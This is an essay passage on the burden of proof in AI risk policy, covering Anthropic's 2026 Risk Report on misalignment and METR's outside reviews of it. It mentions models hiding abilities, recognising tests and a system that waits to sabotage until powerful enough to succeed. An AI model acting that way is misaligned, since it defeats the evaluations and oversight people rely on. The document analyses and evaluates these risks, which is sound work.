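People who can't agree on a probability often argue instead about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict AI, and Price places it on those who want to dismiss the danger. Price takes the example of the emergency room from the philosopher Heather Douglas. She contrasts it with the criminal court, which acquits some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones.

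The comparison helps explain both positions. A burden of proof sets how probable something must be before anyone acts on it, and that threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who thinks it ten times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one should convict only when guilt is more than about 91% likely. In the example above, the government should fund research if the risk is above about one in 17,000, but should choose a halt over doing nothing only if the risk is above about 0.3%. The same evidence can therefore be enough to justify funding research but far too weak to justify a halt.

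Price argues only that people should take the risk seriously, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose restrictions, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. It is reasonable to demand near-certainty, as Price does, from someone who wants to stop all work on the problem, but not from everyone who merely opposes a ban.

It also matters who has the evidence. An AI company can test its unreleased models and read its own incident logs, while its critics mostly can't. Critics who have to prove the danger may fail only because the company hasn't published the evidence they need. A promise to stop unless there is good evidence of safety puts the burden of proof on the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had dropped such a promise from its safety policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied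 that the company needed flexibility.

### Low risk, weak proof

Anthropic publishes arguments that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case about misalignment into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report also lists its own weak points, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report.

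METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

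The distinction between probability and confidence matters in practice. A best guess that the risk is "low" may be enough to let people keep using a model that the company could withdraw. It is much weaker support for building a far more capable model, because the reviewers were reassured by the current model's limits, which the next one is supposed to overcome.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

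METR had reached similar mixed verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found some of the supporting claims weak. Its agreement rested partly on several weeks of use without a major incident, which is reassuring about everyday misbehaviour but much less so about a system that would wait until it was powerful enough to succeed. In May, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February report on AI systems automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

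METR had far more access for a deeper investigation in the autumn, but it could not freely share what it found. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

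Anthropic said the deletions were meant to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. If that is true, full openness might add to the danger, much as Sunstein would expect. But some of the secrecy also protects the company's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much.

Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work. Scientists with no stake in the industry could judge the evidence for themselves and find out which evaluators were too friendly to the companies that gave them access.

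A legal duty to publish such evidence would do well on most of the rules above. It costs far less than a halt, a government can repeal it, and it would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible, since customers want to know whether AI systems are reliable. It would reduce the risk only if someone acted on the results. METR's judgement about the July models can't be extended to more capable ones, so governments would have to decide in advance what they will do if the next assessment is worse.
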